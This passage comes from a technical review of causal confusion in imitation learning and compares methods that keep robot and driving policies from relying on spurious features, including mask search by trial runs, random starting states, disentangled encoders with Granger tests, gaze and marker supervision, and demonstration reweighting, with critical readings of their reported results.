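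Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing environments would mistake X₁ for a cause. That is true of methods that keep every feature with a stable relation to the action. Invariant causal prediction would avoid the mistake, but it wouldn't help build a policy. Because traffic is identical across the environments, the empty set also passes the test, and the procedure returns no causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors.

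Chen and colleagues tested whether the two principles work better together. They used recordings of two control tasks from several environments and added a spurious feature that behaved the same way in all of them. They trained policies with cloning, IRM, DIGIC and a combination called IRM-DIGIC, then compared them in a new environment. IRM did about as well as cloning, and IRM-DIGIC did best.

This result agrees with Example 1 but is weak evidence for the explanation. Bica and colleagues found that IRM rarely improved on cloning even without an invariant spurious feature, and Reddy and colleagues found that it performed much worse than ordinary methods on tabular data. IRM may therefore have failed here for other reasons. Running it without the added feature would have shown whether that feature caused the failure. The researchers also designed the tasks here so that comparing environments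 would not be enough to identify the causes, so the results don't indicate how often this happens in practice.

### Choosing a mask by trial runs

De Haan and colleagues use one environment but let the learner act in it or question the expert. They first train a single network to imitate the expert from any selection of the features. For each training example, they draw a random mask, multiply the features by it, and give the network both the masked features and the mask.

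The search for the best mask then repeats four steps.

1. Draw a mask, favouring features with high scores. All the scores start at zero.
2. Let the policy attempt the task with that mask, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, using all the attempts so far.
4. Use the regression weights as the new scores.

At the end, the policy keeps the features with positive scores.

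The regression makes the search practical because it estimates only n scores for n features, although there are 2ⁿ possible masks. Hopper's 14 features give 16,384 masks. For the Atari games, the researchers used descriptions of 30 or 50 numbers, and 30 numbers already give about a billion masks. Even in the first stage, a million random masks would cover less than 0.1% of these, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

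The regression assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward, which can mislead the search at first. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 100 with the cause alone, 90 with the cause and a spurious feature, 50 with the spurious feature alone, and 0 with neither. Averaged over all four masks, including the spurious feature raises the reward from 50 to 70, so the first fit gives it a positive score. The cause gets a much higher score, so later attempts mostly include it. Once fewer than one in six attempts leave out the cause, the spurious feature's score turns negative.

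In Mountain Car and Hopper, with the previous action as the spurious feature, the policies found by the search performed nearly as well as policies that never received that feature. The search took tens of attempts, and de Haan and colleagues confirmed that it had found the right mask. GAIL, a rival method that trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 attempts on Hopper. In the Atari games, the search matched the comparison policy without the spurious feature in Pong and UpNDown, and improved on plain cloning in Enduro.

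The version that questions the expert runs the policy under random masks to collect situations, picks those where the policy's actions vary most between masks, and asks the expert what to do in them. It then scores each mask by how well the policy's actions under that mask match the expert's answers. In Mountain Car and Hopper, this recovered part of the lost reward with far fewer questions than DAgger, the classic method of asking the expert about the situations the policy reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of questions for Mountain Car and tens of thousands for Hopper. Questioning the expert was ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues' explanation is that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

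Both versions need each feature to be either a cause or not a cause, rather than a mixture of the two. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix Mountain Car's three features, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to the expert.

### Varying only the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) control how each demonstration begins instead of relying on rewards or queries to the expert. In the middle of a run, almost all variables are correlated because they share the same past. The first step has no past, so choosing the starting state at random removes the one remaining source of shared influence.

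The method records many expert runs from random starting states. It masks a feature unless the feature's first value and at least one of the expert's first few actions depend on the same variable of the starting state.

In the brake-light example, the brake light's first value doesn't depend on where the car or the pedestrians are, because nobody has braked yet, so the method masks it. The neighbouring car is harder to mask. On a test track, experimenters could set the traffic light and the neighbour's motion with separate coin tosses. The driver's first actions would then depend only on the traffic light, and the method would mask the neighbour. It would not mask a scaled copy of a variable that the expert's action depends on, because the copy depends on that variable too.

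Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations their method almost never masks a real cause. They are right to guard against this mistake, because missing a cause can badly harm a policy's performance. Their proof assumes that the expert's rule doesn't change over time, that the expert uses only information derived from the underlying state, and that any reaction comes within a known number of steps. They also prove that random starting states never make the method lose a correct mask and sometimes let it find another.

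The tests used camera images of CartPole and of Reacher, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. A coloured square or a moving dot showed the previous action. The masked policy did far better than plain cloning in both tasks. It did nearly as well as a policy whose designers had covered the signal by hand, although a gap remained in Reacher.

The training is offline, but the method can't use existing records because someone has to arrange the starting states. That is feasible with a robot but impossible in a hospital. The method also needs many demonstrations, since each run supplies only one data point per test. Pfrommer and colleagues used 1,000 expert runs for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher, while ICIL worked with 20 or fewer per environment.

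### Environments made from the recordings

Newer methods often create the environments themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DILL, a method for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. DILL alters recordings by changing the viewpoint, the surroundings, the camera or the image quality. One network learns a representation of each moment that stays the same across alterations, and another learns a representation of the alteration. The policy then learns to predict the first representation for the next few moments and bases its actions partly on that prediction.

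In one test, Kim and colleagues trained policies on one group of tasks shown only from the left and another shown only from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. The ordinary policy never completed the task in the instruction, and often carried out a task that had been shown from that viewpoint in training. DILL raised the success rate to 58% and lowered a score for following the viewpoint instead of the instruction from 0.73 to 0.05.

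On a broader benchmark of visual changes, DILL succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, against 57.7% for the best competitor, OpenVLA-OFT, but there is a trade-off that the average doesn't show.

| Condition | DILL | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 81.6% | 95.3% |
| Different camera position | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Different lighting | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Different background | 70.0% | 93.6% |
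| Sensor noise | 68.7% | 49.9% |

DILL did much better when the camera was moved and worse in three of the other four conditions, including the original one. The two policies differ in more than their treatment of environments, so the comparison doesn't show how much invariance itself lowers performance. A policy with DILL's architecture and the same altered recordings, but without its new training terms, averaged 38.2% under the visual changes, which suggests that the altered recordings alone were not enough.

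Creating artificial environments requires knowing which changes should leave the action unchanged. This is easy to decide for lighting but harder for a hospital measurement, where the aim is to find out whether clinicians respond to it.

In *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues (2024) split each observation into a state and a noise part, as ICIL does. Their system then searches for the small change to the noise part that most alters the computed state, and trains the encoder to resist that change. It doesn't need labels for which environment each recording came from. On three simulated control tasks and BeamRider, it did better in new environments than methods that had those labels. However, the policy practised in several environments during training, so the method isn't offline.

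Other work applies invariance to different parts of the problem. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) infers the expert's reward function and penalises spurious correlations in it. A policy trained on this reward function did better when the environment's dynamics changed. *TransMASK* (2026) works offline and learns a masked state representation together with the policy, assuming that the expert ignores the nuisance variables.

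Collecting recordings from more places can make the causes harder to identify. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in large robot policies to training sets that combine many smaller ones, each with little variety and very different from the others. If one laboratory records only cup-lifting on a blue table and another only drawer-opening on a white one, the colour of the table predicts the task perfectly. The invariance principle can't help here because it relies on comparing the expert's responses to the same causes in different surroundings, and the data contain no examples of the same causes in both laboratories.

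### Which route suits which problem?

| Route | What it needs | Main assumption | A spurious feature it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence tests | Varied recordings from one environment | The recordings contain every direct cause | An exact copy of a cause |
| Comparing environments | Recordings from at least two environments | The expert's rule stays the same while the spurious features change | A neighbouring car that follows the light equally closely in both towns |
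| Trial runs | Tens of attempts with a total reward for each, or answers from the expert | The spurious feature already does harm in the trial environment | A copy that changes only in a later environment |
| Random starting states | Control over how demonstrations begin, and many new ones | The expert uses only information derived from the state | An exact copy of a cause |

Recordings from many environments can't replace trial runs, as the brake light example shows. The expert is driving in every recording, so the light follows competent braking in every town. Its relation to the driver's next action may hardly vary between towns, and comparing them might then give no reason to drop the light as an input. Trial runs are therefore still better for endogenous shift, while comparing environments suits exogenous shift.

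In offline imitation, only the first two routes in the table are available, and the same recordings can serve both. One way to combine them is to pool the recordings from all the environments, choose features with independence tests, and then test whether the environment's label still helps to predict the action once those features are known. In Example 1, the independence tests would drop the neighbouring car. If the recordings lacked the light, these tests would keep the car, and the label test would detect no problem because traffic behaves identically in both towns. If the neighbouring lane had its own signal in one of the towns, the same motion of the car would go with different stopping rates in the two towns. The label test would then detect a problem but not identify what the recordings lacked.

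## Can the approach handle images instead of named variables?

Independence tests and comparisons between environments are both ways of choosing from a list of features, such as speed, distance to the next car and the colour of the traffic light. Many robots and cars have only a camera, so they need a way to turn images into features before either method can be used. A good test afterwards can't correct mistakes made in that step.

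### Why pixels make poor candidates

Recolouring one pixel of a red traffic light would not change what a driver does, so no pixel is a direct cause by Chen and Bhatia's definition, even though the driver is responding to something in the image. Testing each pixel given the others would also discard all the lamp's pixels, because they are nearly identical.

Pixels don't keep the same meaning from frame to frame either. As the car approaches the junction, the lamp moves across the image, and a pixel that showed the lamp a second ago now shows the sky, so a fixed mask over pixels can't consistently include or exclude the lamp.

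The number of pixel values is also a problem. A colour image of 480 by 640 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so DIGIC's covariance matrix would have about 850 billion entries. *CIVIL*, the study of the robot that could aim at either the cup or the bowl, argues that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This seems too pessimistic for the linear policy in its proof. With d independent features and n recorded moments, fitting the weights adds about d/n times the expert's noise variance to the squared error, so keeping this added error constant with twice as many features takes about twice as many recorded moments. Even at that rate, raw images would require far too many.

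### When one number mixes a cause with something else

The usual solution is an encoder, a network that condenses each image into a shorter list of numbers. But the encoder won't necessarily use one number for each thing in the scene.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the expert responds to the distance X with A = 2X + noise, and the spurious feature is W = X + noise of variance 0.25. Suppose an encoder outputs F = X + W and G = X − W. This encoding loses no information, and the expert's rule becomes A = F + G + noise. Both F and G are direct causes by Chen and Bhatia's definition, because changing either one while holding the other fixed changes X.

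The table shows the mean squared error of the best linear policy for each mask, in the original environment and in a new one where W has the same variance but no longer follows X.

| Features the mask keeps | Error, original environment | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 1.24 | 3.23 |
| G only | 5 | 5 |
| F and G | 1 | 1 |
| X only (if the encoder had separated it) | 1 | 1 |

Keeping both F and G works here because the data are unlimited. But the policy can then compute W exactly, as half their difference, so this is ordinary cloning on X and W. No mask over F and G gives the policy X while hiding W.

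The mixing can also make the tests misleading. G equals the noise in W with its sign reversed, so G alone carries no information about the action. The PC algorithm would drop G in the first round, keep F, and return the policy with an error of 3.23. The two influences cancel exactly, as with the fog and the thin traffic, but here the encoder causes the cancellation, not anything unusual about the expert or the scene.

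A **disentangled** description avoids this by giving each underlying factor its own number. A common way to try to learn one is the β-VAE, a kind of variational autoencoder (VAE). It trains an encoder together with a second network that rebuilds the image from the encoder's numbers. A penalty limits how much information the numbers carry and favours numbers that vary independently. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

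Independence alone doesn't determine which description is right, though. In the example, X and W − X are independent, and a mask that keeps only X would be correct. But W and X − 0.8W are also independent and describe the scene just as completely. The expert's rule then becomes 1.6W + 2(X − 0.8W), which needs both variables. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* cites earlier work for the view that disentangling is almost impossible without built-in assumptions about the answer.

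### Two causes out of 128

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, nevertheless tried disentangling first and then selecting causes. They recorded a rule-based autopilot in one town of the driving simulator CARLA. An existing imitation policy, the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), plans the car's path, and their method, CIM, takes over control of its speed.

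1. Draw the surrounding vehicles as boxes in a small grey image, seen from above.
2. Condense the image into 128 numbers with a β-VAE (β = 6).
3. Test whether each number's history helps to predict the autopilot's speed, and keep those that pass. Two did.
4. Train a small network to predict the next speed from the last three values of those two numbers.
5. Accelerate if the predicted speed is higher than the current one, and brake otherwise.

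The method uses only recordings, so it counts as offline imitation. It is also the method for images most similar to DIGIC, since step 3 is a kind of conditional independence test.

Step 3 tests for **Granger causality**, a notion from economics. One series Granger-causes another if adding its past to everything else known so far reduces the error in predicting the other's future. Suppose a driver's next speed is half the current speed, plus the (suitably scaled) distance D to the car in front, plus noise. D and the noise each have variance 1, and D is unrelated to the current speed. Predicting from the current speed alone gives a mean squared error of 2. Adding D lowers it to 1, so D passes. Adding the brightness of a billboard doesn't change the error, so the brightness fails the test.

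The test finds the true causes only under *causal sufficiency*, the assumption that the recordings contain every variable that may influence the target. Suppose the recordings lack D but include a neighbouring car's position, equal to D plus noise of variance 0.25. Adding that position lowers the error from 2 to 1.2, so the test wrongly identifies the neighbouring car as a cause. The result also depends on which variables the prediction already uses. When D is recorded, the neighbouring car's position fails the test if the prediction already uses D, but passes if it uses only past speed. Samsami and colleagues define the test in the stricter way, but their description of the tests they ran doesn't make clear whether each one controlled for the other 127 numbers.

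Causal sufficiency fails in their own set-up because they left the traffic lights out of the image. They reasoned that in their busy towns there was usually a car in front near a light. That makes the car in front a proxy for the light, which would fail when the policy reached a red light on an empty road. Their scores would show this only if it led to a collision with another car or a stall, the two kinds of failure they counted. A stall meant that the car stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

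### Where the improvement came from

The researchers ran 100 driving tasks in the training town and 100 in a second town. The failure rates below include those for two variants, one that skips the selection and one that uses an ordinary VAE instead of the β-VAE.

| Version | Stalls, training town | Collisions, training town | All failures, training town | All failures, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
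| DIM alone | 40% | 25% | 65% | 74% |
| CIM with all 128 numbers | 4% | 18% | 22% | 42% |
| CIM with the two selected numbers | 6% | 14% | 20% | 38% |
| CIM with an ordinary VAE | 77% | 4% | 81% | 78% |

CIM cut failures by 45 percentage points in the training town, and a version without selection cut them by 43. In the second town, the reductions were 36 and 32 points. With 100 tasks per town, differences of two or four points often arise by chance. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a separate module to set the speed based on the other vehicles. Neither of these versions gives that module the car's own past speed, which may explain why both rarely stall.

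Selection also did little to protect the policy from the change of town. Failures rose by 18 points with the two selected numbers and by 20 with all 128.

Selection looked more useful in a third town with roundabouts and five-lane junctions. After the researchers adjusted both versions there with only 100 examples, the selected version failed 29% of the time and the full version 38%. This is plausible because a network with two inputs has much less to relearn. But the evidence is thin. If this test also had 100 tasks with one run each, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The researchers mention repeated runs of each task, which would make the evidence somewhat firmer.

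The variant with the ordinary VAE failed badly, mostly by never starting. The researchers take this as proof that disentangling is vital, and the failure is what one would expect if the selection discarded half of a mixed pair like F and G. But that variant also selected its inputs. The researchers report no version with the ordinary VAE and all 128 numbers, which would have shown whether the encoder or the selection caused the failure.

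The disentangling was imperfect even in the successful version. Changing one of the two chosen numbers and rebuilding the image moved both the car in front of the policy's car and the car behind it. Changing the other number altered how many cars were in front. The policy therefore still receives information about the car behind, and no mask over these numbers could remove it without also removing information about the car in front.

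The images were also unusually easy. The simulator already recorded every vehicle's position, and the researchers drew the positions as boxes because an image can represent any number of cars. CIM thus turned named variables into an image and then tried to recover something like named variables from it. This doesn't show that the same steps would work on the view through a windscreen.

### Is disentangling necessary?

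*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* adds a mask to ACT (the Action Chunking Transformer), a robot policy that predicts a hundred steps of action at a time, and calls the result Causal-ACT. It offers a proof that the expert's rule can still be identified however the features influence one another, even in loops.

The proof shows that the features determine the action (up to noise), which ordinary cloning also relies on. It uses a known result that a single variable's equation has a unique solution exactly when the variable is not its own direct cause. The action depends only on the features, so its equation has a unique solution. This is correct, but a unique solution does not guarantee that a mask can hide W. In the mixed example, A = F + G + noise also has a unique solution, yet no mask over F and G can hide W.

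The experiment is more informative. A simulated robot had to pick up a red cube with its right arm and pass it to its left. Six other cubes were present in every demonstration, always in the same positions and colours, but were absent from the test. The table gives the share of successful transfers, averaged over three trained policies with 50 attempts each.

| Policy | Success without the six cubes |
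|---|---|
| ACT | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, mask chosen by search | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, all features kept | 0.02 |
| ACT, demonstrations with 1 to 6 other cubes, each number equally likely | 0.91 |
| ACT, demonstrations always with six other cubes, in varied places and colours | 0.34 |

With the six cubes in place, ACT had succeeded 89% of the time and Causal-ACT 96%, so the fall to 23% clearly shows a policy depending on things that should not matter.

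The mask search uses de Haan and colleagues' regression on the rewards from trial runs, so it is not offline. The paper doesn't specify whether the six cubes were on the table during the search. If they weren't, the mask would have been chosen under the test conditions, but if they were, the rewards would contain little evidence about which features to drop, because even plain ACT nearly always succeeds with the cubes present.

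It is also doubtful that the search found the causes. The mask covers 153,600 numbers (512 for each cell of a 15-by-20 grid over the image), and the search made 50 attempts. The rewards from 50 attempts cannot determine a regression weight for each number. The search can still find a mask that works well, but that wouldn't show which features the expert used. Each number also corresponds to a fixed place in the image, so a fixed mask has the same trouble with moving objects as a mask over pixels.

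A random mask, which uses no causal information, raises ACT's success from 0.23 to 0.48. Over 40% of the total gain therefore probably comes from training under constantly changing masks, which works like dropout. The search accounts for the rest, which is too large to dismiss. The 0.02 with all features kept is less meaningful than it looks, because every mask in training kept about half the features and the network had never seen anything like a full set. The paper suggests the same explanation.

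### People who point out what matters

Most recent work on image-based robot policies gets its information about causes from people or from different data. None of the methods in the rest of this section tests conditional independence.

The expert's gaze is one source of information. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements while they played 15 Atari games and drove in CARLA. They turned the gaze points around each moment into a smooth heatmap over the image, then penalised the policy's network during training when its activity was distributed differently from the heatmap. The trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

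When the games showed the previous action as a symbol on the screen, gaze raised the score by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning, but the effect varied widely between games. In Frostbite, the symbol lowered cloning's score from 1,652 to 991, and gaze brought it back to 1,602. In Road Runner, the symbol lowered the score from 13,118 to 9,177, and gaze made almost no difference (9,166). In CARLA, the gain was 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. Using gaze for only a fifth of the recordings still worked reasonably well in the two games tested.

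The proof assumes that irrelevant things never influence where the expert looks, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that people get distracted. They also say the method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information is spread over time instead of confined to one part of the image. Gaze is also a coarse signal, since it shows that a driver looked at the car in front but not whether its distance or its brake lights mattered.

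*CIVIL* relies on the teacher to identify what matters in the scene. Before demonstrating a task, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects, and during the demonstration names the important things aloud. Software then blacks out everything else in the images. The policy learns from these masked images, and a second encoder learns to compute the same features from the full images, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech afterwards.

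In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block only on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while the competing methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of the advantage may come from training the encoder on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position. These images probably included blocks in the middle, though without demonstrations of how to pick them up.

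The user study is a fairer comparison because it limits the teacher's time. Ten people taught a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each teaching method. After training on about seven minutes of their data, the robot succeeded over 77% of the time with markers and speech and about 40% with plain cloning, even though plain cloning had 15 demonstrations and the other method had 13. Eight of the ten people had experience with robots, so complete beginners might do worse.

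Gaze and markers have to be captured while the demonstrations are recorded, which rules out old logs. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, avoid this by labelling videos afterwards. An annotator clicks on the relevant objects in one frame, and software extends the labels to the other frames. A network trained on many such videos then predicts the relevant regions for new images and instructions. When the researchers adapt a large robot policy to a task, they add a penalty for any mismatch between the policy's attention and the predicted regions.

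The method was tested on a real robot arm with π0.5, a general robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, using 30 attempts per condition. With unneeded furniture parts lying on the table, the method raised the success rate from 0.30 to 0.67 for assembling a drawer and from 0.20 to 0.53 for assembling a lamp. The gain was smaller for folding cloth next to unfamiliar socks (0.47 to 0.57), where the three extra successes could easily be luck. The drawer policy still did better without the clutter, at 0.83, so the method removes much of the clutter's effect but not all.

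All three methods can identify the inputs that causal discovery was meant to find, even when the recordings don't contain enough information to do so. If a bowl always stood beside the cup, no test on the recordings can show which one the teacher was aiming at, but the teacher can say. The result is only as good as the person's judgement, because annotators mark what they think is relevant to the task, which may differ from what the expert responded to. This difference matters little for a cup on a kitchen table, but probably a great deal for a clinician's decision.

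### Making a misleading cue hard to use

*Artificial Foveated Perception* steers attention, but attention is an imperfect guide to what influences a policy. *When Listening Becomes Easier* tested this on pairs of simulated tasks. In the training data, each task in a pair always appeared from its own viewpoint. The test swapped the viewpoints, so the instruction matched one task and the view matched the other. Penalising attention to the image worked for some small policies, but π0, the predecessor of π0.5, still carried out the task that matched the view in 68% of the swapped tests.

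Their own method, task scrubbing, did better. An extra classifier predicts the task from the policy's visual features, while training adjusts those features to make the predictions wrong. π0's success in the swapped tests rose from 0% to 48%, and it no longer followed the view at all. With π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs, and success under the original viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%.

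After training, a simple classifier could still predict the task from the visual features, but this information had kept shifting during training, so the instruction became the more reliable signal. A policy can thus learn to ignore a spurious feature that still reaches it, whereas DIGIC and CIM try to exclude such features. Learning to ignore them suits images, where excluding a feature completely is difficult. But the method requires task labels, and the experiments cover only two tasks at a time.

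The same study compared different policies trained on identical recordings. Without scrubbing, π0 followed the view in 99% of the swapped tests. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, never did, though it completed the right task only 10% of the time. An independence test can identify which features are redundant, but it uses only the recordings, so it would give the same result for both policies and could not predict which one would misuse those features.

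### Changing the demonstrations

Ordinary ACT trained on more varied demonstrations achieved the best result in the cube experiment. Moving and recolouring the six extra cubes raised success only from 0.23 to 0.34. Varying their number from one to six, with each number equally likely, raised it to 0.91, because scenes with one or two extra cubes look much more like the empty table in the test. Choosing that variation requires guessing what will change, as designers of artificial environments also have to do. When the change is easy to guess and demonstrations are easy to collect, it is hard to do better than this method.

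When new demonstrations are hard to collect, researchers can reweight the old ones. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the policy.

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task several times.
2. For each action in those attempts, estimate how much more or less likely it would have been if a given demonstration had counted slightly more in training.
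3. Add up these effects, counting them positively in successful attempts and negatively in failed ones.
4. Drop the demonstrations with the lowest totals, or use the totals to choose among new ones.

This is the method that rebalanced the bookshelf robot's demonstrations. On a simulated benchmark, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations matched the best published results. The method isn't offline, because step 1 needs trial runs, and the shortcut must do harm in some of them. If the misleading background still predicts the right action in every run, the harmful demonstrations look useful.

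Very general models may reduce the need for these methods. Guo and colleagues also tried their approach with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on selected tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that adds distracting objects and other visual changes to robot tasks. They couldn't retrain the model, so they changed only its prompt, and it succeeded 99.6% of the time. Smaller robot policies still needed the correcting network described earlier. With two hours of human data, that network raised π0.5's success rate on a real socket-insertion task from 10.0% to 53.3%.
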